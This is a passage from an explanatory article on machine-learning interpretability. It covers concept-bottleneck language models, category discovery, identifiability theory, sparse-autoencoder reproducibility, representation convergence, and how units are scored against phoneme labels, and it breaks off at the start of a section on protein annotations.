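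It may also help explain why the model needs a residual. The design that Ismail and colleagues described in December 2025 had none, so every prediction had to pass through the named and discovered units. A small model that Guide Labs later trained this way chose the right ending for a short passage about 31% of the time, compared with 36% for a model with a residual. But Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Perhaps the residual matters more during training than afterwards, though the two tests also used models of very different sizes.

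### Larger models, steering and criticism

Guide Labs trained models of many sizes with and without the concept module, using both its own training method and ordinary next-word prediction. It concludes that the module carries a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. The fitted trends are less consistent. Adding the module raised the exponent for how quickly the best model size grows with computation from 0.53 to 0.62 for next-word models, but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.50 for models like Steerling-8B, with wide margins of error. The smallest models are also hard to compare with large ones, because the concept module makes up 89% of the weights in the smallest model and only 4% in Steerling-8B.

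Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and 2025 and trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Steerling-8B is therefore reasonably good for the amount of computation used to train it, but the models it was compared with are well behind today's best.

Guide Labs also reports that interpretability improves with scale. Larger models recognised the named concepts more accurately, their named directions matched the names better, they kept the named and discovered parts more separate, and they relied less on the residual. The first two measures concern only named units, and the other two concern totals. None tests whether an individual discovered unit has one meaning, so it remains unclear whether those units become easier to understand as models grow.

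Steering tests the named units more directly. After the main training run, Guide Labs added the directions of 72 randomly chosen concepts to the model's hidden layers and checked whether its text expressed them. About a third of the concepts never became active at any strength, so an exact split of the output had evidently not given reliable control over the earlier layers. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to added directions. A combined score for expressing the concept and writing well, with a maximum of 2, rose from 1.02 to 1.15, about the same as the 1.16 the earlier version scored when the prompt simply described the concept.

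Some readers of the release objected that Steerling-8B is essentially a language model with a sparse autoencoder in front of its output layer. They worried that training the units to match labels could make the model look interpretable while other parts of it determine the output. The linear output partly addresses this worry, because each unit makes a real contribution to the final score that anyone can calculate. But the module runs only after all 32 layers. If those layers have already selected "risk", the units show that result but not how the model reached it. Guide Labs says it does not claim that people can understand the entire model.

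The published evaluations are Guide Labs' own. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes Steerling-8B's computation step by step, including how it combines the two kinds of unit and calculates the residual, but it doesn't test the design. The company has released the weights and the code for running the model, but not the training code. Outsiders can therefore examine the finished units but can't easily retrain the model to find out whether a different independence penalty would produce the same ones.

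### Known and new categories of image

An image classifier can also combine named and discovered units, with each output standing for a whole category. For example, a collection might contain photographs of 200 bird species. People have labelled some photographs of 100 species, and the unlabelled photographs show all 200. Generalised category discovery is the task of sorting every unlabelled photograph into either a labelled species or a new group.

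Kai Han, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman studied an easier version, novel category discovery, in 2019. It assumes that every unlabelled image belongs to a new category, so the classifier never has to decide whether an image belongs to a labelled one. Sagar Vaze and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Generalized Category Discovery* (2022).

Xin Wen, Bingchen Zhao and Xiaojuan Qi developed a widely used method, SimGCD, in 2023. Their classifier has one output for each known species and one for each new group. It learns from a joint objective:

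loss = λ × (error on labelled images) + (1 − λ) × (disagreement between two views − β × spread)

λ and β set the balance between the terms. The first term, the usual cross-entropy, ties 100 outputs to species names. The second applies to all images, labelled or not. A program makes two altered versions of each photograph, for example by cropping it differently, and the prediction for one version serves as the target for the other. The classifier could satisfy this by putting every photograph in the same group, so the objective also rewards spreading the predictions across groups.

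The spread is the entropy of the average prediction. With four possible groups, it is ln 2 = 0.69 if the photographs divide evenly between two of them and ln 4 = 1.39 if they divide evenly among all four. Rewarding a high spread keeps the new outputs in use, but it also favours groups of equal size, a poor assumption for a collection with many sparrows and few eagles. Wen and colleagues combine this objective with a loss that trains the network to produce similar activations for two versions of the same photograph and for photographs with the same label.

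Unlike the discovered units in Steerling-8B, these outputs can't vary independently, because the probabilities for each photograph must add up to one. Training therefore favours putting each photograph clearly in one group. But the groups may not be species, since the same photographs could be grouped by background or pose.

Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman examined this problem in *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (2023). They made artificial images that can be sorted equally well by the objects' shape, texture, colour or number. Only the labelled categories indicate which grouping people want. If the labelled categories are shapes, the new ones should be shapes too. The labels therefore affect the discovered units as well as the named ones, and whether a discovery counts as correct depends on what people have already chosen to label.

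The number of new groups is usually unknown too. Vaze and colleagues' 2022 method clusters all the images once for each of many possible totals, then keeps the total whose clusters best match the labels on the labelled images. It estimated 231 categories for the 200 bird species, 230 for 196 models of car, and 520 for 683 species of plant. The method assumes that the new categories are about as fine-grained as the labelled ones. Many published results instead come from classifiers that were given the true number.

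Given the true number of categories, the 2022 method correctly sorted 57% of the unlabelled photographs of known bird species and 49% of those of new species. SimGCD raised these figures to 66% and 58%. On cars, SimGCD correctly sorted 72% of the photographs of known car models but only 45% of those of new ones. By 2024, SelEx, a method by Sarah Rastegar and colleagues, exceeded 80% on both known and new bird species. Part of that gain came from starting with a stronger pretrained network.

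To calculate these scores, researchers match each group to a species in whatever way gives the highest total, then compare the result with labels they withheld from the classifier. The "new" species are therefore unlabelled only during training, and ornithologists named them long ago. The scores can also penalise a grouping that reflects a real difference. Male red-winged blackbirds are black with a red shoulder patch, while females are streaky brown. If a classifier puts them in separate groups, the benchmark will count one of the groups as a mistake.

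## Would different models, and people, arrive at the same concepts?

The artificial images made by Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman can be grouped in four equally good ways. For other data, infinitely many sets of concepts fit equally well, so two models could learn different units from the same examples without either being wrong. A set of underlying variables is identifiable if the data and some stated assumptions allow only that set, apart from trivial changes such as reordering or rescaling the variables.

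### Two bell curves and a rotation

Suppose that photographs of birds differ in only two ways, the size of the bird and the warmth of the light. Each quantity follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1, and the two are independent. Now define two other quantities by turning the axes 45 degrees:

u = (size + warmth) / √2

v = (warmth − size) / √2

Both *u* and *v* have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For Gaussian variables like these, zero covariance implies independence, so *u* and *v* are also independent and follow bell curves. A plot of size against warmth is a round cloud that looks the same at any rotation.

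A model with one unit for size and one for warmth therefore generates the same photographs, equally often, as a model with one unit for *u* and one for *v*, so collecting more photographs wouldn't help tell the models apart. Nothing in the data supports the view that only the first model has found the real concepts, although that is what people would say.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem extends beyond bell curves. Any two or more independent continuous variables can be replaced, in infinitely many ways, by new variables that have the same joint distribution but each depend on all the old ones. One way is to stretch each variable until it follows a bell curve, rotate the result, and undo the stretching. For example, if size and warmth are spread evenly between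 0 and 1, the point (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0) on the bell-curve scale, (0.71, −0.71) after the rotation, and (0.76, 0.24) at the end. The new variables are still independent and evenly spread.

The theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary data. A method might still work for data with a particular structure if it favours solutions with that structure. Assumptions about the model are not enough by themselves, because the favoured solution may not be the true one.

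Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 small models on simple images with known underlying factors, using six methods popular at the time. The random seed, which sets a network's starting weights, and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

### Assumptions that restore a unique answer

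One such assumption is that the sources are not Gaussian and the mixing is linear. If size and warmth are spread evenly, their plot is a square, and turning it by 45 degrees produces a diamond. At the corner where *u* is largest, *v* has to be zero, so *u* and *v* are dependent even though their correlation is still zero. Only the original axes give independent variables. Pierre Comon proved the general result in 1994, and it is the basis of independent component analysis. The result fails if the mixing can be any smooth function, because stretching and rotating then produces other solutions again.

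Changes across environments can help even with Gaussian variables. Suppose a second collection of photographs comes from a reserve where bird size varies more, with a variance of 4, while the light varies as before. Size and warmth are still independent, but *u* and *v* now have a correlation of −0.6. A model whose units must be independent in both collections therefore has to use size and warmth. According to *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025), when the mixing is an unknown non-linear function, a standard approach needs 2*n* + 1 sufficiently different environments for *n* variables. For the 112 labelled bird concepts, that would be 225 environments.

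Sparsity, the assumption behind sparse autoencoders, can also restore uniqueness, because a rotated set of units needs more active units to describe the same inputs. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved a strong version of this. Suppose every list of activations is a sum of at most *K* out of *M* fixed directions, and the directions are distinct enough that no two sparse codes coincide. Suppose also that every set of *K* features can occur together, at sufficiently varied strengths. Then:

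- No other set of directions can describe every input exactly with fewer than *K* active units.
- Any other set of exactly *M* directions needs more than *K* active units for some inputs.
- Any set of fewer than *M* directions needs at least 2*K* active units for some inputs.

Peng and colleagues call the original directions atomic features. The condition on combinations is hard to meet, because 100,000 features with 32 active at a time give more than 10¹²⁴ combinations, and many of them probably correspond to no sensible text. The theorem also assumes that atomic features exist, so it can't prove that they do.

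### Learning concepts by comparing classes

Zheng and colleagues start from the observation that children learn partly by comparing kinds of things. Their theorem requires labels for the classes, such as species, but not for the concepts. It also doesn't assume that concepts are linear, Gaussian or of any other particular type.

Suppose three species differ in three concepts:

| | Red wing | Hooked beak | Long tail |
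|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | yes | no | yes |
| Species B | no | yes | yes |
| Species C | yes | yes | no |

With only species A and B, the theorem guarantees a unit for red wings that doesn't respond to beaks or tails, and a unit for hooked beaks that doesn't respond to wings or tails. But both species have long tails, so the remaining unit might mix tail length with something else. Adding species C solves this because C has red wings and a hooked beak but no long tail, so comparing it with A isolates the tail.

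Zheng and colleagues call the general condition structural diversity. For each concept, there must be a group of classes in which only one class has the concept and the others between them have every other concept that varies by class. The theorem also has these conditions:

- Each photograph determines the values of all the concepts in it.
- The concepts vary independently within a class.
- The concepts vary enough from example to example to reveal which classes affect them.
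- The model reproduces the distribution of photographs for each class exactly, and links classes to concepts as sparingly as the data allow.

Each learned unit then corresponds to one true concept, though perhaps on a different scale or with high and low reversed. Concepts that don't depend on the class, such as lighting, can be separated from the rest as a group, but separating them from one another requires further assumptions.

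Real data probably meet these conditions only in part. Zheng and colleagues give the example of dog breeds that all share features such as "barks" and "furry", so no comparison between breeds isolates either feature. Independence within a class is also doubtful. Among red-winged blackbirds, only males have black bodies and red shoulder patches, so the two concepts are strongly correlated. A bird photographed from behind may hide its beak, so the photograph doesn't determine every concept.

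In tests on five collections of real images, the method found units that seemed to control the sleeve length of a pullover, the heel height of a boot and whether a flower was in bloom. Some concepts stayed entangled, particularly in photographs of human faces. The collections don't record the true concepts, so people judged success by looking at how the images changed. This test favours concepts people already recognise and can't show that the theorem's conditions held. The theorem is most useful for concepts that differ between well-chosen classes, and its guarantee for pairs of classes still applies when some other concepts can't be separated.

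### Do sparse autoencoders find the same units twice?

A simple way to test identifiability in practice is to retrain a sparse autoencoder with a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, keeping the language model, the text and its order the same. They paired the units of the two runs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a unit as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its partner's, where 1 means identical.

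Only 42% of about 33,000 units were shared between runs on Pythia 160M, a small language model. The figure was 30% for 131,000 units on the larger Llama 3 8B. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical run's units appeared in no other run. Agreement between runs rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries (sets of learned directions). It was also higher for the older autoencoders with a standard sparsity penalty than for top-k ones.

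Many of the unshared units still had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A single run therefore misses some units that people could interpret. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

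Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k autoencoders with 16,384 units each on GPT-2. On average, a unit had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, though most units reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. That average is much higher than the earlier figures, but the model and dictionary size differed, and only the decoder directions had to match.

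The units that nearly always reappeared accounted for most of the reconstruction, and removing them harmed GPT-2's predictions far more than removing the unstable ones. The unstable units were active less often and tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automated descriptions, compared with 11% for the stable units.

The unstable units also look like a case of the rotation problem. The individual directions changed between runs, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. Some overlap is expected, because the region's effective dimension is about 60% of that of the whole space. But a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked almost as well on other runs, which is better evidence that the region is reproducible. When Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from features confined to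 a few dimensions, the autoencoders likewise recovered the region but not the individual features.

Better methods can raise agreement between runs. Choi and colleagues designed an autoencoder that searches for the best sparse code for each input. The directions it found in different runs had an average similarity of 0.84, which was 18% above the average of six other methods but only 2% above the best of them. Its lead over the best alternative was larger for the units' strengths, at 13%. In artificial data, methods whose runs agreed more also recovered the true directions better (correlation 0.90). Agreement between runs is therefore some evidence of recovery, although runs could also agree because they share a bias.

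### What changes as the dictionary grows

The units discovered depend on the size of the dictionary as well as the seed. In feature splitting, several narrower units in a larger dictionary replace one unit from a smaller dictionary. In feature absorption, the broad unit remains but does not activate in some cases that a narrower unit covers. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a unit for words that start with "L", which may be inactive for "lion" because another unit responds to that word.

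Peng and colleagues explain both effects with a family of three atomic features: "pet", "dog" and "cat". If the dictionary has room for only one unit, the best choice is roughly "pet", which is active for the whole family. With room for two, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", because each animal then needs one active unit instead of two, but no unit responds to pets in general. With room for three, it can have separate units for "pet", "dog" and "cat".

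This makes an unusual prediction, that a broad unit which disappears as the dictionary grows should eventually come back. Peng and colleagues tested it on models that turn texts into lists of numbers, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units. For one of these models, they measured how often the most general unit for words starting with "a" was active for particular two-letter beginnings:

| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
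|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, three other units were active instead in most of these cases. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active units at once as the largest. Much of the splitting may therefore come from setting the limit on active units too low.

The theory also predicts that a dictionary too small for all the atomic features will still recover the most common ones, so they should persist in larger dictionaries. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 units had a match in all five larger sizes. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for PCA. These results are hard to reconcile with the units being arbitrary, but they don't show that every direction is atomic.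 The proof guarantees recovery of only a small share of a dictionary's units.

Stability across seeds also doesn't ensure stability across dictionary sizes. In one example from Choi and colleagues, a small dictionary had a "golden retriever" unit, but the closest matches in a dictionary four times larger were six units for things like fur, tails and puppies. Two methods that were less consistent across seeds kept almost the same broad unit at both sizes.

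### Natural abstractions and condensation

AI safety researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect quite different minds to form similar concepts. As LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* states it, most systems affect distant things only through a small amount of information, and many kinds of mind will learn to use roughly the same summaries, including the ones people use. The air in a room contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone deciding whether to open a window needs to know little more than how warm and stuffy the air is.

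Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make part of this precise. They consider two agents that make the same predictions but use different hidden variables, and ask when one agent's variables must be expressible in terms of the other's. An introduction to the idea, also called *Natural Latents*, illustrates it with two pictures: Alice draws random green and purple lines, and Bob copies only the green lines and adds his own purple ones.

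The green lines meet two conditions. Once someone knows them, Alice's picture gives no further information about Bob's, and anyone can read them off either picture alone. Any two variables that meet both conditions must determine each other. Once the first variable is known, the two pictures are independent. The second variable can still be read off either picture, and anything that can be read off each of two independent pictures must be constant. So the first variable determines the second, and by the same argument the second determines the first.

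This result is about information, so it doesn't solve the rotation problem. If the green lines contain two independent Gaussian quantities, one agent could store those quantities and the other their sum and difference. Each agent's variables could be computed from the other's, but their individual units would not match.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is about how information divides into pieces. Suppose a clerk at a bird reserve answers two questions, what the male of a species looks like and what the female looks like. Both answers need the same sheet of information about the bird's shape, and each needs another sheet about plumage. The clerk keeps the sheets in notebooks, must fetch every notebook relevant to a visitor's questions, and aims to fetch as little as possible.

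| Filing system | Male only | Female only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete notebook for each answer | 2 sheets | 2 sheets | 4 sheets |
| One notebook for everything | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One notebook for shape and one for each plumage | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Only the last system reaches the minimum in every column. In the mathematical version, the minimum is the entropy of the answers, and a system that always reaches it is a perfect condensation. Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same questions match, in that the combined contents of a notebook and all the more general notebooks the clerk fetches with it determine the contents of the corresponding set in the other system. Nearly perfect systems match approximately, but some information may end up in a neighbouring notebook. *Condensation and Relevance* notes that people sometimes call this kind of representation "symbolic",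 because a small part of it is enough to answer a typical question.

Perfect condensation requires each answer to reveal everything it shares with the others. One toss of a coin gives little evidence about whether the coin is biased, so a set of single tosses has no perfect condensation. The result also depends on which questions are asked. A clerk whose visitors asked only about both sexes together would have no reason to separate shape from plumage.

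Both theories are better developed as mathematics than as descriptions of trained networks. The review *Natural Abstractions* separates the broad hypothesis from one proposed mathematical account of it, proves several of that account's results, and criticises the research programme's progress and methods. The theorems don't establish the broad hypothesis, which could still be true if the mathematical account failed.

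### Do representations converge as models improve?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. In one test, they took a set of captioned photographs and listed each item's ten nearest neighbours, once according to an image model and once according to a language model that read the captions. If the two lists share two items, the overlap is 0.2. Overlap tended to be higher for more capable language models.

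Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations have no real similarity. Models with more activations per layer get higher scores by chance on measures that compare all distances at once. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best pair also scores higher by chance. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, recalculated the score each time, and counted only how far the original score exceeded what shuffled captions could produce.

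They compared 204 pairs of image and language models on 1,024 captioned images. The correction lowered the correlation between centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common global measure, and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

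Later work disputes the extent of even this agreement. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that neighbour overlap falls on larger test sets, and that recent language models no longer align better with vision models as their reasoning improves. Image and language models agreed well on broad categories but less well on the order of items within a category. More detailed captions improved alignment only up to a point. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that the measures differ both in scale and in what they compare, since some compare relations between items and others compare exact distances.

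Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute much of the disagreement to the measures used. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of a thousand items but the closest 0.01% of a hundred thousand, so a fixed number of neighbours measures similarity at a finer scale as the test set grows. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the test set, overlap stayed nearly stable. They also found that the correction for choosing the best pair of layers can remove a real trend. With the layers fixed in advance, CKA still rose with the size of the language model after correction, so they regard global convergence as an open question.

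*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to. That description of the evidence seems fair for broad similarities but too strong for exact geometry.

These scores don't measure whether individual units match. Rotating a model's activations leaves every distance unchanged, so two models could have a perfect score even if all their neurons respond to different mixtures of concepts. Peng and colleagues tested for matches more directly by comparing dictionaries of 131,072 units for two text models, one from Google and one built on Llama. They found about 11,000 pairs of units whose activity correlated at 0.7 or higher, including units for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and species of milkvetch. Only about 8% of each dictionary matched, but such specific matches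 would be very unlikely by chance.

### Reasons to expect foreign concepts

Models and people may still form different concepts because they receive different information. Male and female blue tits look much alike to people, but their crowns reflect ultraviolet light differently, and the birds can see this. A network trained on ultraviolet photographs could learn a unit for the difference, while someone with ordinary photographs would have no reason to form the concept. The theorems about agreement don't apply here because the two sets of photographs contain different information.

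Today's models may agree partly because they learn mostly from text that people wrote and photographs that people chose to take. Peng and colleagues note that essentially all human languages have words for "knee", "river" and "red", and suggest that this is because these concepts help describe the world efficiently. But speakers of all languages also have similar bodies and live on the same planet, so the shared words are weak evidence about minds with different bodies living elsewhere.

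Memory also matters, because a person can keep only a few things in mind at once, while a large model can store many exceptions and rare combinations. Peng and colleagues' results for words beginning with "a" show that changing a dictionary's size and its limit on active units can change which concepts get their own unit, even when the underlying model and data stay the same.

Learners with the same data can also form different concepts because their goals differ. In Othello, "black" is useful to a spectator, but "mine", meaning the current player's discs, is more useful for predicting legal moves. Shi and colleagues proved for a simplified setting that two learners with different objectives can agree on which of two items is closer to a third while disagreeing about the distances. Several related predictions failed on networks that didn't meet the theory's assumptions, so the theory isn't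 yet a general account of how objectives shape representations.

### What each view predicts about discovered units

If nothing in the data or training singles out one set of units, new seeds should produce new units that cover the same space. This describes the unstable units in GPT-2 fairly well, but not the many that reappear in nearly every run. The atomic theory predicts that the most common features will recur across seeds, dictionary sizes and collections of text, and that most differences will be among rare ones. The evidence so far supports this better than the view that the features are completely arbitrary or the view that there is a single complete list of them.

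The Platonic hypothesis predicts that better models will agree more about which inputs are similar. It predicts matching units only if something else, such as sparsity, also fixes the directions. Condensation predicts that systems that efficiently answer the same range of questions will divide information in similar ways. A model trained for a narrow task could therefore have different units from a general one.

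The natural abstraction hypothesis goes further and predicts that people will recognise most of the important units, or at least be able to learn what they stand for. The opposing view is that models with the same sensors, data and goals may share units that people lack. Agreement between models fits both views. A better test would be to look for a unit that recurs across many models and strongly affects their predictions, but that people can't describe or learn after a serious attempt. The matches that Peng and colleagues publish can't provide this test, because a list of examples that readers can recognise will consist of concepts with names.

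## How can a discovered unit be compared with human labels?

A discovered unit has no name until someone compares it with concepts people already use. The usual method is to record when the unit is active on a set of human-labelled examples and measure how well its activity matches the labels.

### Overlap, precision and recall

Suppose a discovered unit in the bird classifier is active on 100 photographs, annotators have labelled 80 photographs "red wing", and 60 photographs are in both groups. Precision is the share of the unit's photographs that have the label, and recall is the share of the labelled photographs on which the unit is active. Intersection over union divides the number of photographs in both groups by the number in at least one group, which is 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 in this example. The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

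Suppose someone re-examines the 40 unlabelled photographs on which the unit was active and finds that 30 of them show a red wing that the annotators missed. The label should then cover 110 photographs, and the unit is active on 90 of them.

| Measure | Original labels | After adding the 30 missed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 60/100 = 0.60 | 90/100 = 0.90 |
| Recall | 60/80 = 0.75 | 90/110 = 0.82 |
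| Intersection over union | 60/120 = 0.50 | 90/120 = 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

The unit is the same in both columns, so a mediocre score can come from poor labels. But this correction favours the unit, because the person looked for missed red wings only where the unit was active. If the annotators also missed 30 red wings in the other photographs, recall would be 90/140 = 0.64 and intersection over union would be 90/150 = 0.60. A fair correction also re-examines a random sample of the photographs where the unit was inactive.

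Guide Labs had a similar problem with the model that labels its training text. A missing label doesn't mean the concept is absent, so any correct label missing from the original set would count as a false positive and lower precision. The company therefore had a language model rate the labels on a five-point scale. Predicted labels on new passages averaged 2.94, compared with 3.50 for the original labels.

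The scores also depend on a cutoff, because a unit's strength is a continuous number and someone has to decide how strong counts as active. A higher cutoff usually raises precision and lowers recall. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues made intersection over union a common measure for image networks. They compared the region where a unit was active with the region people had outlined for a concept, and counted the unit as a detector if the intersection over union exceeded 0.04, so a "detector" can match its concept much more weakly than the word implies.

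### Matches that arise by chance

The significance of an overlap of 60 photographs depends on the size of the collection. If the unit and the label were unrelated, they would share 100 × 80 / *N* photographs on average, where *N* is the total number of photographs. That is 0.8 photographs in a collection of 10,000, but about 60 in a collection of 133.

Comparing more units with more labels produces more chance matches. Comparing 100,000 units with 1,000 labels means testing 100 million pairs. If an unrelated pair passes the test one time in a million, about 100 unrelated pairs will pass, and the label in each will look well supported. Trying five cutoffs for every pair and keeping the best could raise that number to as many as 500.

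Researchers can reduce false matches by setting a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of even one false match below 5%, the threshold would have to give each unrelated pair only about a one in two billion chance of passing. Researchers can also test the successful pairs again on new examples. If one unrelated pair in a hundred passes the second test, only about one of the 100 false matches will remain. To estimate how many matches arise by chance, they can shuffle the labels among the examples, repeat the whole search and count the matches.

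A match between a unit and a label can be far better than chance and still be poor. In the collection of 10,000 photographs, an unrelated unit and label would share ten or more less than one time in ten million, yet an overlap of ten gives an intersection over union of only 0.06. Testing on new examples from the same source also can't reveal a misleading correlation that runs through the whole source, such as red-winged blackbirds always appearing among marsh reeds.

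### Speech units and phonemes

Speech is a good test for these measures because linguists already have a detailed set of named concepts for it. A phoneme is a class of sounds that speakers of a language treat as the same. The "p" in "pin" and the "p" in "spin" are the same phoneme in English, although only the first comes with a puff of air. Linguists call such variants allophones.

Speech models learn from recordings without transcripts, for example by predicting hidden stretches of sound. Researchers often group the resulting activations into clusters with k-means and assign each short slice of a recording the number of its nearest cluster. Each cluster is a discrete unit. To compare the units with phonemes, researchers use a program that aligns a transcript with the recording and marks when each phoneme occurs.

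*HuBERT* (2021), which introduced one of these models, scored units in both directions. Phone purity measures how well a unit predicts the phoneme, and cluster purity measures how well a phoneme predicts the unit. A third score is the share of the uncertainty about the phoneme that disappears once the unit is known:

1 − H(phoneme | unit) / H(phoneme).

*Improving Spoken Language Modeling with Phoneme Classification* (2024) reports a phone purity of 0.685 and an information score of 0.669 for 500 units, but a cluster purity of only 0.093. A unit therefore predicts its phoneme fairly well, but a phoneme hardly predicts which unit will occur. Much of this difference arises because there are far more units than phonemes. English has about 40 phonemes, which leaves 12 or 13 units for each, so even a perfect code that divided each phoneme evenly among its units would have a cluster purity of about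 0.08. Fine-tuning the model on 100 hours of labelled speech raised phone purity to 0.858 but cluster purity only to 0.131.

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech* (Abdullah, Shaik and colleagues, 2023) uses entropy to measure how each phoneme is spread over the units. The study used recordings of 630 American speakers and two models with 640 units each, one trained on English and one on many languages. A phoneme's entropy would be zero if every instance of it produced the same unit, but no phoneme came close to that. The average was 3.97 bits for the English model, equivalent to choosing among about 16 equally common units, and 3.52 bits for the multilingual one.

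The spread is largely systematic. Vowels, whose pronunciation varies more, had higher entropy than consonants, and largely the same phonemes were most variable in both models (correlation 0.92). Phonemes that linguists describe as similar also tended to produce similar mixtures of units. The correlation between linguistic distance and distance between unit mixtures was 0.63 for the English model and 0.61 for the other, and it was higher among vowels than among consonants. Abdullah and colleagues conclude that the units represent events smaller than a phoneme. But part of the spread may come from their method, which pools all the units that occur during a sound. The vowel in "my" glides from one mouth position to another, so it would look variable even if everyone pronounced it identically.

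Some of these smaller events probably have names too. *Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment* (2025) found that allophones form subclusters within a phoneme in the activations of speech models. In *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* (2025), increasing the number of units gave each phoneme a more specific set of units without scattering it across unrelated ones. A unit that looks like a fragment of a phoneme might therefore match a single label in a phonetician's finer transcription.

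Other codes depend more on context. *Probing the phon* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) examined Mimi, a network that compresses speech into discrete codes. For 14 of the 15 phonemes that occurred in both test sentences, the mixture of codes differed significantly between the sentences. The average difference was 0.61 on a scale where 0 means identical mixtures and 1 means no codes in common. Mimi's first set of codes therefore has no stable inventory of phoneme-sized units, although two sentences are too few to show which features of the context matter.

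Whether units match phonemes also depends on how many units may share a label. Suppose two units and two phonemes occur together in 80 slices of speech as follows:

| | Phoneme "a" | Phoneme "t" |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 40 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 35 | 5 |

A many-to-one assignment labels each unit with its most common phoneme. In an example with two units and 80 slices of speech, both units are labelled "a", and 75 slices are correct. A one-to-one assignment requires a different phoneme for each unit and chooses the pairing with the most correct slices. In the same example, it labels unit 1 "a" and unit 2 "t", and 45 slices are correct. Many-to-one scores are inflated when there are many units. If every slice had its own unit, the score would be perfect even though the units had captured nothing reusable.

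*DiscoPhon* (Poli, Khentout and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixes the number of units. The benchmark covers 12 languages, which must be excluded from the models' pretraining data, and allows ten hours of unlabelled speech in each. The many-to-one test uses 256 units, and the one-to-one test uses as many units as the language has phonemes, plus one for silence. The main score is the phone error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra phonemes in the resulting transcription divided by the number of phonemes in the correct one. If a model transcribes the three phonemes of "cat" correctly but inserts two extra vowels, the error rate is 2/3, or 67%. The rate can exceed 100% if there are enough extra phonemes.

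The average error rates on six test languages, after the models had trained on the ten hours, were:

| Model and pretraining speech | Many-to-one | One-to-one |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, 3,966 languages | 114% | 192% |
| HuBERT, about 20 languages | 98% | 179% |
| SpidR, 3,966 languages | 65% | 133% |
| SpidR, about 20 languages | 62% | 137% |

Poli and colleagues attribute the large gap to the assignment rule rather than the smaller number of units. Common vowels and silence occupy several units, so a strict pairing has to assign some of those units to rare phonemes that they fit badly. Extra phonemes made up 69% of the last model's errors in the many-to-one test, which means the units often change in the middle of a phoneme. That model's error rate ranged from 41% in Basque to 96% in Mandarin.

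The labels are also imperfect. They come from automatic transcriptions of standard pronunciations, so they may include sounds that the speaker changed or dropped, and linguists disagree about how many phonemes some languages have. Still, the comparison shows fairly clearly that current models learn a great deal about phonemes without labels but do not divide speech into phonemes.

Phoneme labels also omit everything in a recording that isn't a speech sound. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two speech models and found units for laughter, whispering and background noises. Each of these units would look unmatched in a comparison with phonemes, although the sound it represents has an ordinary name. More than half of the autoencoders' units recurred when training started from a different random seed.

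### Protein features and missing annotations

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden amino acids much as a text model fills in missing words. Biologists have spent decades recording the functions of different parts of proteins in databases such as Swiss-Prot, which expert curators maintain. For example, Swiss-Prot marks binding sites, and it also marks domains, which are stretches of a protein with a characteristic structure or function.

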